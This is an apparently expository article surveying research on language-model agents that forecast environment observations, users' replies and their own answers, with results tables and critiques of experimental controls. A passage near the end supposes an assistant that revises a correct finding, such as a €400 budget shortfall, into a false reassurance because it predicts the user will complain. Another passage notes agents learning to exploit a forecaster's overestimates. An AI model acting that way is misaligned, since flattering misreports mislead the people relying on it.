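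Forecasting did not help every model. Qwen2.5-7B, which proposed molecules in a single round without tools, scored slightly lower with forecasts (3.94) than without (3.97). Li, Ran and colleagues report 43.6% success for the full method in a preliminary ALFWorld test, compared with 30.0% for a version without prediction.

Writing a forecast makes a model write more about its candidate before committing to it, which might help even if the forecast is wrong. None of these comparisons can rule this out, because they compare accurate forecasting with no forecasting. A better control would have the model forecast the wrong thing.

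### An audit with wrong answers and coin flips

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B three times on 20,000 recorded ALFWorld transitions with the same prompts and settings, changing only the reward. The first run used RWML's reward with the true next observations. The second shuffled the observations, so the reward compared each forecast with a real observation from a different transition. The third gave a reward of 1 or 0 at random, regardless of the forecast.

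They then had each model attempt every test task 64 times, with the currently possible commands listed in the prompt. To measure forecasting, they had each model predict 1,200 new transitions, and a separate language model judged whether each forecast got the effect of the action right.

| Training | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
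| True observations | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% |

Mismatched training made the model much worse at forecasting but tripled its success rate on a single attempt. It produced about 89% of the gain from training with true observations. Coin-flip rewards produced about 73%, even though they contained no information about the game or the forecast. Most of the gain on ALFWorld therefore did not depend on correct forecasts.

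The second column of results measures how many tasks a model can solve at all. If the untrained model had an 11.5% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved nearly all of them within 64 attempts, but it never solved 44% of them. All three kinds of training cut that share to between 13% and 17%, and coin flips cut it the most.

True observations helped mainly on a single attempt, where they beat coin flips by about seven points. That gain is useful because an agent at work usually gets only one attempt. True observations beat mismatched ones by less than three points, though, and that lead could easily be luck. Results in the original RWML experiments varied by about two points between training runs, and the intervals that Che and colleagues publish account for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs.

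Self-distillation produced the same pattern. Success on one attempt was 29.3% when the teacher saw the true next observation and 26.7% when it saw a mismatched one. Within 64 attempts, the mismatched version solved slightly more tasks, 75.5% against 73.0%.

### How training on noise can help

A coin-flip reward is the same on average for every answer, so the model can't learn anything directly from it. Che and colleagues looked at how the models' behaviour had changed. Without training, the model spent about a quarter of its steps repeating the same cycle of actions, and 63% of its steps led to no action, for instance because the command was invalid. After coin-flip training, these figures were 2% and 20%. The model also wrote about a third more text per step, more often compared several possible actions before picking one, and more often changed its mind. The last measure is rough, because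 a language model labelled the changes of mind and an independent review confirmed only 40 of 60 labels.

In one example, an agent trained on mismatched observations wrote that the microwave would not heat the apple it was holding. It considered using the stove, then tried the microwave anyway, which worked. The extra deliberation led to the right action even though the forecast was wrong.

The training caused these changes, but it is unclear which part of it was responsible. Besides the reward, the training rule limited the size of each update and gave a small bonus for varied output, and either might matter. Some of the improvement in forecasting also came from training on noise, since the coin-flip model's accuracy rose by 7 points, compared with 11 for the model trained on the truth.

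The model trained on true observations learned how the game behaves. At 710 points in the game, it favoured the true next observation over a false one roughly 10,000 times more strongly, on average, than the mismatched model did. But once both had reasoned about what to do, they chose similar actions, so what the first model had learned made little difference to its decisions.

A further test shows that the content of the reward still mattered somewhat. Che and colleagues scored the forecasts as usual and then swapped the scores at random within each group. This lowered success on one attempt from 37.3% to 28.4% with true observations and from 34.6% to 31.7% with mismatched ones. Even the score for matching the wrong text helped, possibly because that text came from the same game and still taught the model what ALFWorld's messages look like.

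Within 64 attempts, both versions with swapped scores also did worse than coin flips (87.2%), reaching 71.5% with true observations and 75.5% with mismatched ones. One possible reason is that GRPO learns from a group only when its rewards differ. Eight coin flips all match less than 1% of the time, but eight forecasts of an easy observation may well all pass. The coin-flip model may therefore have received more training. If so, the comparison slightly understates the value of true observations.

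### When the agent writes its own commands

ALFWorld is easier when the agent gets a list of possible commands, because it only has to choose one. Che and colleagues also tested the models without the list. The untrained model almost never produced a command that worked and solved 1.1% of tasks within 64 attempts. Training on true observations raised that share to 52.9%, training on mismatched observations to 70.8%, and training on coin flips to 74.1%. On a single attempt, the model trained on true observations solved 9.0% of tasks, while the other two each solved a little over 14%.

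The model trained to forecast the game's real responses therefore did worse than the controls. The immediate cause was that 65% of its steps still failed to produce an action, compared with 50% for the mismatched model. It is unclear why learning the real responses would have this effect. The training may have improved the model's descriptions of results while weakening its ability to write commands, but nobody has tested this.

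The result was similar but weaker in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, which the researchers tested only without a list of commands. Of 200 tasks, the untrained model solved 19 within 64 attempts, the true-observation model 23, the mismatched model 29 and the coin-flip model 32. The true-observation model forecast correctly 72% of the time and the mismatched model 10%, yet the mismatched model solved slightly more tasks.

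Che and colleagues then used coin flips to train a model that browses websites from screenshots. It solved about 80 of 201 tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 70 for the untrained model. The abstract reports the relative gain, 14.3%. The absolute gain is about 10 tasks, or five percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1 to 19 tasks. No model in this test trained on true observations, so the result shows only that noise can help in web browsing too.

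The audit has other limits. Qwen2.5-7B is small and two years old, and a model that already writes valid commands and rarely gets stuck in loops has much less to gain from training on noise. For such a model, correct forecasts might account for more of any remaining gain. The main tests also used text games with simple rules. Still, any study of forecast training should include a control of this kind, since a higher score after training is weak evidence that the forecasts helped. Chu and colleagues define the value of a world model by the decisions it makes possible, and by that standard forecasting accuracy can be misleading.

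### Forecasting first, then practising the task

The audit tested the models straight after forecast training, but developers usually then train the agent with rewards for completing tasks. On ALFWorld, Xu and colleagues compared this task training with and without a first stage. Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.3% success with task training alone, 84.4% with RWML first, and only 60.8% with exact-text fine-tuning first. Most of the gain from RWML came from tasks outside the training domain, where success rose from 71.9% to 81.8%.

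The order of training therefore matters less than the kind of forecast training. However, the comparison has no first stage with mismatched observations or coin flips, so the extra six points may come partly from something other than correct forecasts. Adding these controls would be easy and useful.

Xu and colleagues found some evidence that forecast training adds something distinct. Training changes a neural network's matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Each change can be split into pieces that each respond to one pattern in the input and add one pattern to the output. They took the 500 strongest input patterns and the 500 strongest output patterns from forecast training, and tested how much the later task training relied on each set. On tasks inside the training domain, the fully trained agent succeeded 87.0% of the time. Success was still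 83.6% when they kept only the part of the task training that used the input patterns, but fell to 60.4% when they kept only the part that used the output patterns. Removing those output patterns did not lower success.

So the two training stages respond to much the same features of the situation but write their results in different places, which means task training need not erase the forecasting skill. Consistent with this, a model that learned to forecast first kept most of that skill after task training, while task training alone left the model worse at predicting the next observation than it was at the start.

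Merging the weights of a forecast-trained model with those of a task-trained model, without further training, raised success from 78.3% to as much as 83.2%, nearly as high as training in sequence. On τ²-Bench, where an agent uses tools and talks to a simulated customer, forecast training and task training again shared input patterns but not output patterns. However, keeping only the part of the task training that used the shared input patterns preserved less of the improvement than it did on ALFWorld.

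Agents with both kinds of training also explored a little more. In about the same number of turns, they saw 9.7 different states per task, compared with 8.1 for agents with task training alone. Each kind of model solved some tasks that the others failed, so the combined agent was not just a better version of the task-trained one.

### Forecasting what the agent needs to know

If correct observations matter so little, the next observation may be a poor thing to learn to predict. An agent that opens a drawer will see what is in it, but it may need to know whether it can carry two objects at once. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent's own uncertainty determines what it learns.

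Agent-Authored World Modeling starts from recorded games. At each state, the agent writes three beliefs about the environment and three open questions whose answers could change its next action. A search program then finds relevant transitions in other recorded games. A larger model reads them and writes a short explanation that answers the questions where it can and corrects beliefs that the evidence does not support. The agent trains on these explanations, then briefly imitates successful games, and finally trains on the task with reinforcement learning.

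Cai and colleagues compared this with next-observation training and with no forecast training on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These are the success rates after reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs.

| Test and model size | No forecast training | Next observation | Agent-authored explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
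| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 74.0% | 76.8% | 83.1% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 84.6% | 86.7% | 90.1% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 59.4% | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| WebShop, 7B | 70.6% | 73.2% | 76.6% |

Training on explanations beat next-observation training by 3 to 6 points in every case, though the larger model gained less. Most of the advantage on ALFWorld came from the harder kinds of task, such as cooling an object or finding two objects. The gap was wider before reinforcement learning, when the smaller model solved 24.7% of ALFWorld tasks after training on explanations, 3.1% after next-observation training and 12.0% with neither. Training on exact text had again made the model worse.

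Some of the controls are good. Success at this early stage fell from 24.7% to 18.0% without the agent's beliefs and questions, and to 19.3% without the search. It was 14.8% with general reasoning written without any evidence from the game. The advantage also remained when the 7B agent wrote the explanations itself, so it does not depend on a larger teacher.

The study lacks the mismatched control, in which agents would train on explanations that answer some other state's questions. This control would be useful because the agents improved even though only 70% of the explanations agreed with the evidence in a small human check. Agents trained on explanations also wrote longer reasoning during reinforcement learning, about 99 tokens per response on ALFWorld compared with 58 after next-observation training. Che and colleagues also saw longer reasoning after training on noise. I read the two studies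 together as suggesting that training targets close to the agent's decisions work better than raw observations, but nobody knows how much of the benefit comes from the targets being true.

### Looking things up before forecasting

The agents in the audit had practised forecasting but did not have to write a forecast before acting in the tests. Forecasts made just before acting could still help, as they seemed to in the molecule task. They are most useful when the agent can't try an action and then undo it.

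*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with larger models. Agents often do better if they try a task several times and keep the best attempt, but companies won't let an agent repeatedly delete the same records to find the best method. The paper's agent makes its attempts in simulation instead, with a language model simulating the environment. Before forecasting the result of each proposed action, the simulator may make up to six read-only queries to the real system. For the agent clearing old files from a server, it could check whether a file is locked before forecasting whether the deletion will succeed.

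The simulator can also run short programs. If an action replaces a word in a long document, a program makes the replacement and returns the exact text, which avoids copying errors a language model might make. Removing this tool lowered success on all three of the paper's benchmarks.

In principle, a simulator can need far fewer reads if it chooses each one after seeing the last answer. Suppose a customer record points to one of ten accounts, the account to one of ten policies, and the policy to one of ten exceptions, which determines the result. A simulator that follows the chain needs at most four reads, while one that has to pick all its reads in advance faces 1,000 possible paths and, by the paper's bound, needs roughly 900 reads to be right 90% of the time. Real systems are rarely this difficult, but the relevant fact is often several steps away.

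The tests used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B on customer service, everyday apps and office work. The agent simulated 1, 4 or 16 complete attempts, the same model rated them, and the agent ran the highest-rated one in the real environment. With a simulator that made queries, average success across all the tests rose from 48% with one simulated attempt to 67% with sixteen. With a simulator that forecast in one go, without looking anything up, it rose from 13% to 23%. For GPT-5.4 on the retail customer-service tasks, success rose from 49% to 77% with queries and from 5% to 11% without them.

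For the Qwen model, the researchers also compared queries with training, using a version that its developers had trained extensively to simulate environments. The model with queries but without this training scored 12 points higher on average, so access to current facts helped more than learned knowledge of how such systems usually behave.

These results are good evidence that better forecasts lead to better choices among simulated plans. They are weaker evidence that forecasting itself helps, because the main comparison is between simulators and doesn't include an ordinary agent that acts and reads the real result after each step. Because such an agent sees everything the simulator has to guess, it might well beat a single simulated attempt, and possibly the best of sixteen.

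Forecasting also takes a lot of compute. Simulating sixteen plans of ten actions each requires 160 forecasts. If each forecast takes up to six queries, one prediction and one choice of action, that is as many as 1,280 model calls, compared with ten for the ordinary agent. Li, Inan and colleagues report that their method used about as many tokens as other simulators or fewer, but this depended on giving each forecast to a separate copy of the model with a short context. Without that, GPT-5.4 used more than nine times as many tokens.

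The agents that Qian and colleagues tested may have gained so little because they decided when to simulate. Here a fixed procedure makes the agent simulate and compare every plan. This explanation is only a guess, because the models here are also newer and the two studies used different tasks.

### Choosing the most flattering forecast

An agent that picks the plan with the highest forecast value tends to pick one whose value the forecaster overestimates. If sixteen plans are equally good and the forecasts contain random errors, the highest forecast will be too high by about 1.8 standard deviations of the error on average. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. It grows much more when the agent is trained to maximize the forecast, because the agent learns to produce the plans that the forecaster overestimates.

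In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest improvements to how other language models are built. Testing one suggestion meant training a model, which took about 45 GPU-hours for a small one. Reinforcement learning would have needed 25,600 such tests, or more than a million GPU-hours, costing over $16 million. So they had a language model forecast the result of each suggestion, with records of 100 real experiments in its context, and used the forecast as the reward.

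When the forecaster's set of records was fixed, its forecasts got worse as training went on. The suggestions became less like anything in the records, and the forecaster's ranking of them eventually became worse than random. Pausing from time to time to run the suggestions it rated highest, and adding the measured results to its records, largely preserved the quality of the ranking. This took only a small number of real experiments, which tested the cases where an overestimate would do the most damage.

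The trained model, Qwen3.8-27B, was then tested against the larger GPT-6-sol on ten tasks that neither the training nor the records had covered. On conventional language models, its suggestions reduced the error by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 6.5 for GPT-6-sol and 6.2 for GPT-6-sol with 300 real experiments in its context. However, about 39% of Qwen's suggestions made the model they changed worse, compared with 30% for GPT-6-sol with those experiments.

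## Predicting what a person will say next

When an agent talks to a person, its next input is the person's reply. A tool's response usually depends on facts the agent could look up, such as whether a file is locked. A reply also depends on what the person knows, wants and is willing to type, and the agent has little information about those things. But language models are trained on a huge number of conversations, which gives them a good general basis for predicting how people answer.

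### Writing either side of a conversation

Pretraining teaches a model to continue interviews, forum threads and film scripts, whoever is speaking, so a newly pretrained model can write either side of a conversation. In chat training, developers teach it to write the assistant's side, using example conversations that mark where each user turn and each assistant turn begins.

Often only the assistant's turns count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes completion-only masking, which sets the loss, the quantity that training reduces, to zero for every token outside the assistant's turns:

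loss = −Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the assistant's tokens only

Suppose a user asks for a train on Friday, the assistant offers the 9:15, and the user writes "too early". The model reads those words as context for its next answer, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. According to the guide, this is because scoring the user's words wastes training signal and can make the model memorise prompts. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between invented characters, goes further and scores only the last turn.

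With masking, chat training never directly teaches a model to predict the person's replies, but its ability to do so still changes because the same weights produce both sides of the conversation. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models predict real users' messages to ChatGPT. It used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Llama 3 8B scored 98 before chat training and 26 after it. Training the same pretrained model on the users' turns instead produced UserLM-8b, which scored 5.6.

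Chat training did not destroy the ability to predict users' turns. The chat model did better than the pretrained one, perhaps because it had been trained on the chat format, but far worse than a model trained to write as the user. Training on users' turns also worked better starting from the pretrained model than from the chat model, which suggests that chat training pulls a model towards one role.

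### Making the assistant continue as the user

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) gave a chat model a question, let it answer, added the marker that opens a user's turn, and let the model write that turn too. In a second version, the answer came from a real conversation instead. They tested eight Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, two gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7.

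A separate language model judged whether each user turn was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to something specific in the conversation. In one genuine follow-up, GLM-4.7 wrote two cover letters and then, writing as the user, said the concise one was still too long. Repeating the question, continuing the assistant's answer or setting an unrelated task did not count. The judge agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time.

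The results depended heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable token, genuine follow-ups were rare. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 41.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 96.8% for the largest, but none of the eight wrote genuine follow-ups more than 1% of the time. On a set of very hard science questions, the largest Qwen model answered 86% correctly and wrote genuine follow-ups 0.5% of the time. The gpt-oss models answered only 61% to 67% correctly but wrote genuine follow-ups 17% to 21% of the time.

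Sampling at temperature 1, which follows the model's own probabilities, raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate of sensible user replies from 0% to 22% on the maths problems and from 1.5% to 36% on the science questions. So the model gave these replies a fair amount of probability, but they weren't its most likely output. The larger gpt-oss model, however, stayed at 0.1% on the maths problems.

These low rates are weaker evidence about forecasting than they look. A person who gets a complete, correct answer to a maths problem often has nothing to add, so there may be no natural follow-up to predict. When the researchers cut off the end of the answers, GLM-4.7's rate on the maths problems rose from 1% to 55%, because the user now had something to complain about. On real conversations about health and values, the models' rates were between 19% and 48%. The researchers also never asked the models to forecast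 anything. A model that repeats the question when made to write the user's turn might do much better if asked what the user would say next.

The Qwen models repeated the earlier prompt in 78.5% of cases, and the gpt-oss models restated the assistant's answer in 70%, so these failures were not sensible guesses. A forecast module built this way would be useless without further training.

That training can leave the user's turns out of the loss. Shekkizhar and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multi-turn conversations with the loss on the assistant's turns only. Genuine follow-ups on one benchmark rose from 1% to 48%, but accuracy on the maths problems fell from 63% to 40%. Reinforcement learning on similar conversations kept the accuracy but raised follow-ups to only 10%. Learning to hold a longer conversation seems to teach a model something about the other party.

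### How often forecasts match real people

A grounded reply can still differ from what the person would have written. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) compared predictions with real messages. In each test case, a user had received code or a document from ChatGPT and then asked for a change. Eight models each saw the conversation before the request and made five guesses at it, and a judge checked whether any guess matched the edit the user wanted.

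The best model, gpt-6.1-sol, was right with its first guess 28% of the time and with one of its five guesses 47% of the time. Guessing the same five popular requests for every conversation matched 17% of the time. UserLM-8b matched only 11% of the time, so writing in the style of users is a different skill from working out what a particular user wants.

Much of the difficulty comes from information missing from the conversation. gpt-6.1-sol succeeded 57% of the time when the request contained only what a reader could infer from the conversation, such as shortening a text or fixing an error, but only 18% of the time when the request brought in new information. In one case, the assistant had polished an email asking for a training session, and the user wanted to add that it could be held at the team's regular Monday meeting, which had not been mentioned before.

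A system can respond to this by showing its guesses only when they are likely to be right. Kikuta trained a small model to estimate whether a set of guesses contained the user's real request, and hid the set if the estimate was low. At one setting, the guesses shown were right 62% of the time, compared with 47% when none were hidden, but the system showed guesses in only 28% of cases and hid 63% of the correct ones.

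### Remembering only what helps the forecast

Predicting the user's next message after every turn takes a lot of computation if the model has to read the whole conversation each time. *OnePred* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the conversation with a short memory. After each exchange, the model reads its previous memory and the latest message and answer, then writes a new memory of at most 500 tokens and three guesses at the user's next message. It never rereads the earlier conversation, so it loses any detail the memory leaves out.

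Nobody can say in advance what such a memory should contain, so there are no correct examples to imitate. The researchers used reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model saw the full conversation and was rewarded based on its best guess, which taught it which details are useful for prediction. In the second, it saw only the memory, and the reward for the final guess also applied to every earlier memory update.

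In one conversation, a user asked about protein in food, then about health problems, recipes and finally skin care. The memory recorded this sequence of topics in 338 characters, and the model correctly predicted that the user would next ask which foods increase collagen, the protein that keeps skin firm. A model given only the last exchange would probably have predicted another question about skin care.

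On conversations from the same public collection that Naous and colleagues used, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with the memory scored 46.0 out of 100, against 44.4 for one trained on the full history and 44.0 for one trained on the latest exchange alone. The advantage was larger in conversations of ten or more turns (45.4 against 41.7). The model trained on the full history did better when the next question returned to a small detail from much earlier, which was often missing from the memory.

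Chen and colleagues report that OnePred reads about 650 tokens per turn, 22 times fewer than the full history, which exceeds 14,000 tokens by the fourteenth turn. That ratio looks too high. The full history grows by nearly 1,000 tokens per turn, and OnePred also has to read the latest exchange along with its memory, so its input should be about 1,500 tokens and the ratio closer to nine. Even so, OnePred's input stops growing with the length of the conversation, which is what matters most for an assistant that forecasts constantly.

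The scores also apply to the easier part of the problem. Before testing, the researchers used language models to filter out conversations whose next message was unpredictable, which removed about 80% of the public conversations that had passed basic quality checks. The trained model matched the user's intent in 34% of its forecasts for the remaining conversations.

### What people leave unsaid

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing a user's thoughts helps a model predict the user's next message. They asked 1,058 people to do everyday tasks with a chatbot and write private notes on why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 then predicted the participants' next messages with and without the notes, and another model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 for similarity to the real message.

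The average score rose from 21.6 to 30.6 with the notes. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 14 points and the other two models gained 6 or 7. It is unclear from the main description of the experiment whether the notes included the reason for the message the models had to predict. If they did, the gain partly reflects a strong hint, since a note such as "I need this shorter for my boss" nearly reveals the message.

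The models could not infer the contents of the notes from the conversation. Their guesses about a person's reaction to an answer scored 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap with the real reaction. The notes contained about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, but only 450 were evident in the messages.

Knowing the person also makes prediction more accurate. In *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Danry and colleagues (2026) recorded the everyday talk of 14 people with a smartwatch for seven to ten days and had a language model predict what each person would do next in a conversation, such as deflect a question. The predictions scored 0.463 out of 1 from the current conversation alone and 0.597 with rules about the person's habits that the system had found in earlier recordings. With the rules of a randomly chosen other participant, the score was 0.460, so the gain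 depended on knowing that person's own habits. These were conversations between people, and talk with an AI may be more or less predictable.

### Changing an answer before sending it

An assistant can find a fault in its own draft by forecasting the reply. Suppose a person asks it to check whether the March and April budget spreadsheets are up to date. It finds that the March budget is missing three invoices and the April budget is complete. It drafts "The file is missing some invoices. Shall I add them?" and forecasts the reply "Which file do you mean?" It therefore rewrites the draft: "The March budget is missing three invoices, and the April budget is complete. Shall I add the invoices to March?" It now forecasts "Yes, please" and sends the new version. This saves the person from asking a clarifying question and reading a second message.

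The revision works because the assistant already knew which file it meant. If the person had written "delete the old budget" and both files were old, the assistant could only guess the answer to "Which one?", so it should ask.

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a model to predict a user's reply to a draft answer before sending it. At each turn the model asks a question, drafts an answer or submits its last draft as final. After drafting, it writes the reply it expects from the user. Fixed word rules label this reply as satisfied or unsatisfied, and a question mark or a word such as "wrong" or "still" counts as unsatisfied. The model can revise its draft up to three times before the user sees it.

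The training signal comes from the user's reply. For the draft that the model sends, the target is what the user wrote back. For the drafts it discarded, the researchers showed each one to the user afterwards and recorded the reply it would have received, which was possible because the user was itself a language model, Qwen3-32B. The forecast loss for a reply of n tokens is

loss = −(1/n) × log P(reply | conversation, drafts so far)

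The forecast loss trains the model to predict the person's reply, which completion-only masking leaves out of training. It is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the real reply, averaged over the reply's tokens. Reinforcement learning rewards the whole conversation for a good final result, with a small penalty for the number and length of messages. The forecast loss is capped so that its influence on each update is at most half that of reinforcement learning.

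Qwen3-8B was trained on maths problems, programming and document writing. The writing score measures how many words the document shares, in order, with a target text.

| Version | Maths | Programming | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Trained on results, answers directly | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Trained on results, forecasts and revises | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
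| Trained on results and on users' replies, forecasts and revises | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The full method beat the stronger baseline by 5.5 points in maths, 2.1 in programming and 1.2 in writing. This comparison favors the full method because, in programming and writing, the baseline always stopped after its first attempt and never used the user's feedback. The version in the third row is a better control because it has the same loop and reward and lacks only the training on replies. The full method beat it by 1.8, 4.1 and 1.1 points. Each gain is small enough to be luck, but the training on replies also raised the score in all three tasks when the researchers removed the penalty for long conversations.

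In programming, the word overlap between forecast and real replies rose from 14 to 44 out of 100 with training on replies, and fell slightly without it. With that training, users also needed to send 8% fewer replies in programming and 17% fewer in writing. Zeng and colleagues did not train a version on replies from other conversations, the control that Che and colleagues used for forecasts of a text game. Such a version might also get better at revising, just from practice at writing as the user.

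### Where forecast replies go wrong

There are often several reasonable replies to the same message. The person with the two budgets might say yes, ask which invoices are missing, or say that the March budget no longer matters. If these replies have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best single forecast is wrong half the time. Zeng and colleagues' loop makes only one forecast per draft. An assistant could instead sample ten possible replies and revise only if several of them raise the same problem, but this would take about ten times as much computation per draft.

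Simulated users make the problem look easier than it is. When a chat model plays the user, it tends to state its request clearly and cooperate. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 74.6% of maths and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They also found that better assistants were worse at simulating users. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested their assistant with the same simulated user, and both models came from the Qwen3 family, so the assistant may have learned to predict that model's habits. They call a study with real people the most important next step.

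Forecasting the person's reaction can also push an assistant towards pleasing answers. Suppose the person is sure that the March budget balances, and the assistant finds that it is €400 short. It drafts a correct answer and forecasts the reply "That can't be right, please double-check." Zeng and colleagues' rules would label that reply unsatisfied, because they depend only on its wording, not on whether the answer is correct. In their maths data, the rules labelled 20% of the simulated user's replies to correct answers as unsatisfied. If the assistant revises until it expects agreement, it may tell the person that the budget balances.

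Zeng and colleagues did not measure this effect, and their training partly guards against it because the reward in maths and programming depends on whether the answer is correct. Many ordinary requests have no such check. Training on real replies wouldn't remove the risk, because the people in Jin and colleagues' study kept much of their dissatisfaction to themselves, and a polite reply to a poor answer would teach the assistant that the answer was fine. A safer design would let the assistant change how it explains a finding when it predicts a complaint, but require new evidence before it changes the finding itself.

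## Predicting properties of the system's own next answer

To forecast its own answer, unlike a person's reply, a system needs information about itself. A language model seems well placed to have this information because the same network makes the forecast and produces the answer. Researchers can easily test this for short answers by collecting the forecast and the answer separately and comparing them.

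### The hypothetical-question test

A prompt might ask a model to continue the list "sheep, lion, cow", and the model might answer "horse". In a separate conversation, the model is asked what the second character of its answer to that prompt would be. Its prediction is correct if it replies "o".

Researchers ask the model to predict a property of its answer, such as the second letter, because a model asked to predict the whole answer could just answer the original prompt. They also forbid chain of thought, because the model could otherwise write "horse" and read off the second letter, which would test its spelling rather than its ability to predict its own answer.

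Self-prediction scores mean little without a baseline. If a model continues number lists with an even number 80% of the time, someone who always guesses "even" will be right 80% of the time without seeing the prompt. The usual baseline is therefore always guessing the most common answer to each type of question.

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 questions about properties of its own answers, drawn from six sets of prompts, and tested it on six other sets. Training and testing covered the same properties, so a model might practise predicting the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then be asked to do the same for lists of animals. Other properties included the first word of the answer, whether a number would be even, and whether the model would choose the option that earned more money.

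Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the held-out sets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, the models did about as well as the baseline. Part of the rise probably does not reflect self-knowledge, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong prediction. Even after training, GPT-4o did not beat the baseline on some properties, such as the third word of its answer.

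### Comparing the model with an outsider

A trained model could predict itself well just by learning patterns from its training examples, as any outsider could. The more interesting possibility is that it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider can't get from the model's inputs and past behaviour.

In a cross-prediction test, researchers train two models on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, then ask both to predict the first model's answers to new prompts. If the first model does better, it must be using something that the examples don't contain. Binder and colleagues trained the first model to predict itself, which changed its behaviour slightly. They then trained the second model on the changed behaviour, which gave it a small advantage.

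| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of an outsider trained on its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 49.6% | 36.2% (GPT-4o) |

Llama 70B predicted properties of its own answers 17 points better than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o is the stronger model. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama 70B did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with an advantage of less than one point.

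The models predicting other models had enough data. When GPT-4o predicted Llama, its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. That is a little above its score in the main experiment, so the real gap between Llama's accuracy in predicting itself and GPT-4o's in predicting Llama is between 13 and 17 points.

The prompts addressed the outsider as "you" even though they asked about another model's answers, a design flaw that might have widened the gap. Binder conceded this possibility in a forum discussion of the paper. The team had assumed that the wording would stop mattering after thousands of examples but hadn't tested this. He also pointed out that OpenAI's models don't always give the same answer twice, even at temperature 0, which limits how high any score can go.

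The models' uncertainty provides further evidence. Suppose a model would name "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Its forecast of the second character should then be "a" with probability 0.7 and "e" with probability 0.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they gave no direct information about the others. Yet for the second character in the animal lists, self-prediction training cut Llama's average calibration error from 23.0 to 8.7, where 0 is perfect. Another model trained on Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3. Llama's advantage was also clear for the first word, but not for its choices in ethical questions.

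### Changing the behaviour

If a model predicts its own answers from a stored description of itself, that description should go out of date when the model's behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues tested this by taking a GPT-4o already trained to predict its own answers and fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. This fine-tuning included no hypothetical questions about the model's own behaviour, but it shifted GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. In the paper's illustration, the model's choice for the next country in a list changes from Somalia to China, so a correct forecast of the second character has to change from "o" to "h".

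On held-out prompts where the answers had changed, the model's forecasts matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time. The pattern was similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5. The forecasts followed the change in behaviour, though imperfectly. After training on more than 1,000 of Claude's answers, the models began to lose the ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would prevent this.

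If a simulation module uses a separate forecaster trained on a log of an agent's past behaviour, it would need new data after every update to the agent. A forecaster that shares the agent's weights can partly adjust to the update without new data, but sharing weights can also cause problems. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that training a model on a record of its behaviour changes that behaviour, so the model partly describes its earlier behaviour.

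### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict themselves by self-simulation. A language model computes each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers, and one trip through the stack is called a forward pass. Suppose the question asks for the second character of the model's completion of "Near the summits of Mount". Self-simulation would take three steps within a single pass:

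1. The earlier layers process the prompt inside the question and arrive at the completion the model would give, "Fuji".
2. The later layers take that completion and pick out its second character.
3. The model outputs "u" without ever writing "Fuji".

This hypothesis explains several of the results. The forecasts change when the model's behaviour changes because the model computes its answer afresh each time. They are fairly well calibrated because the first step can produce several candidate completions with different strengths.

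It also explains a weakness of GPT-3.5. According to Binder, the model could reproduce its own answers quite well but struggled to extract a property from them, so the problem seems to lie in the second step.

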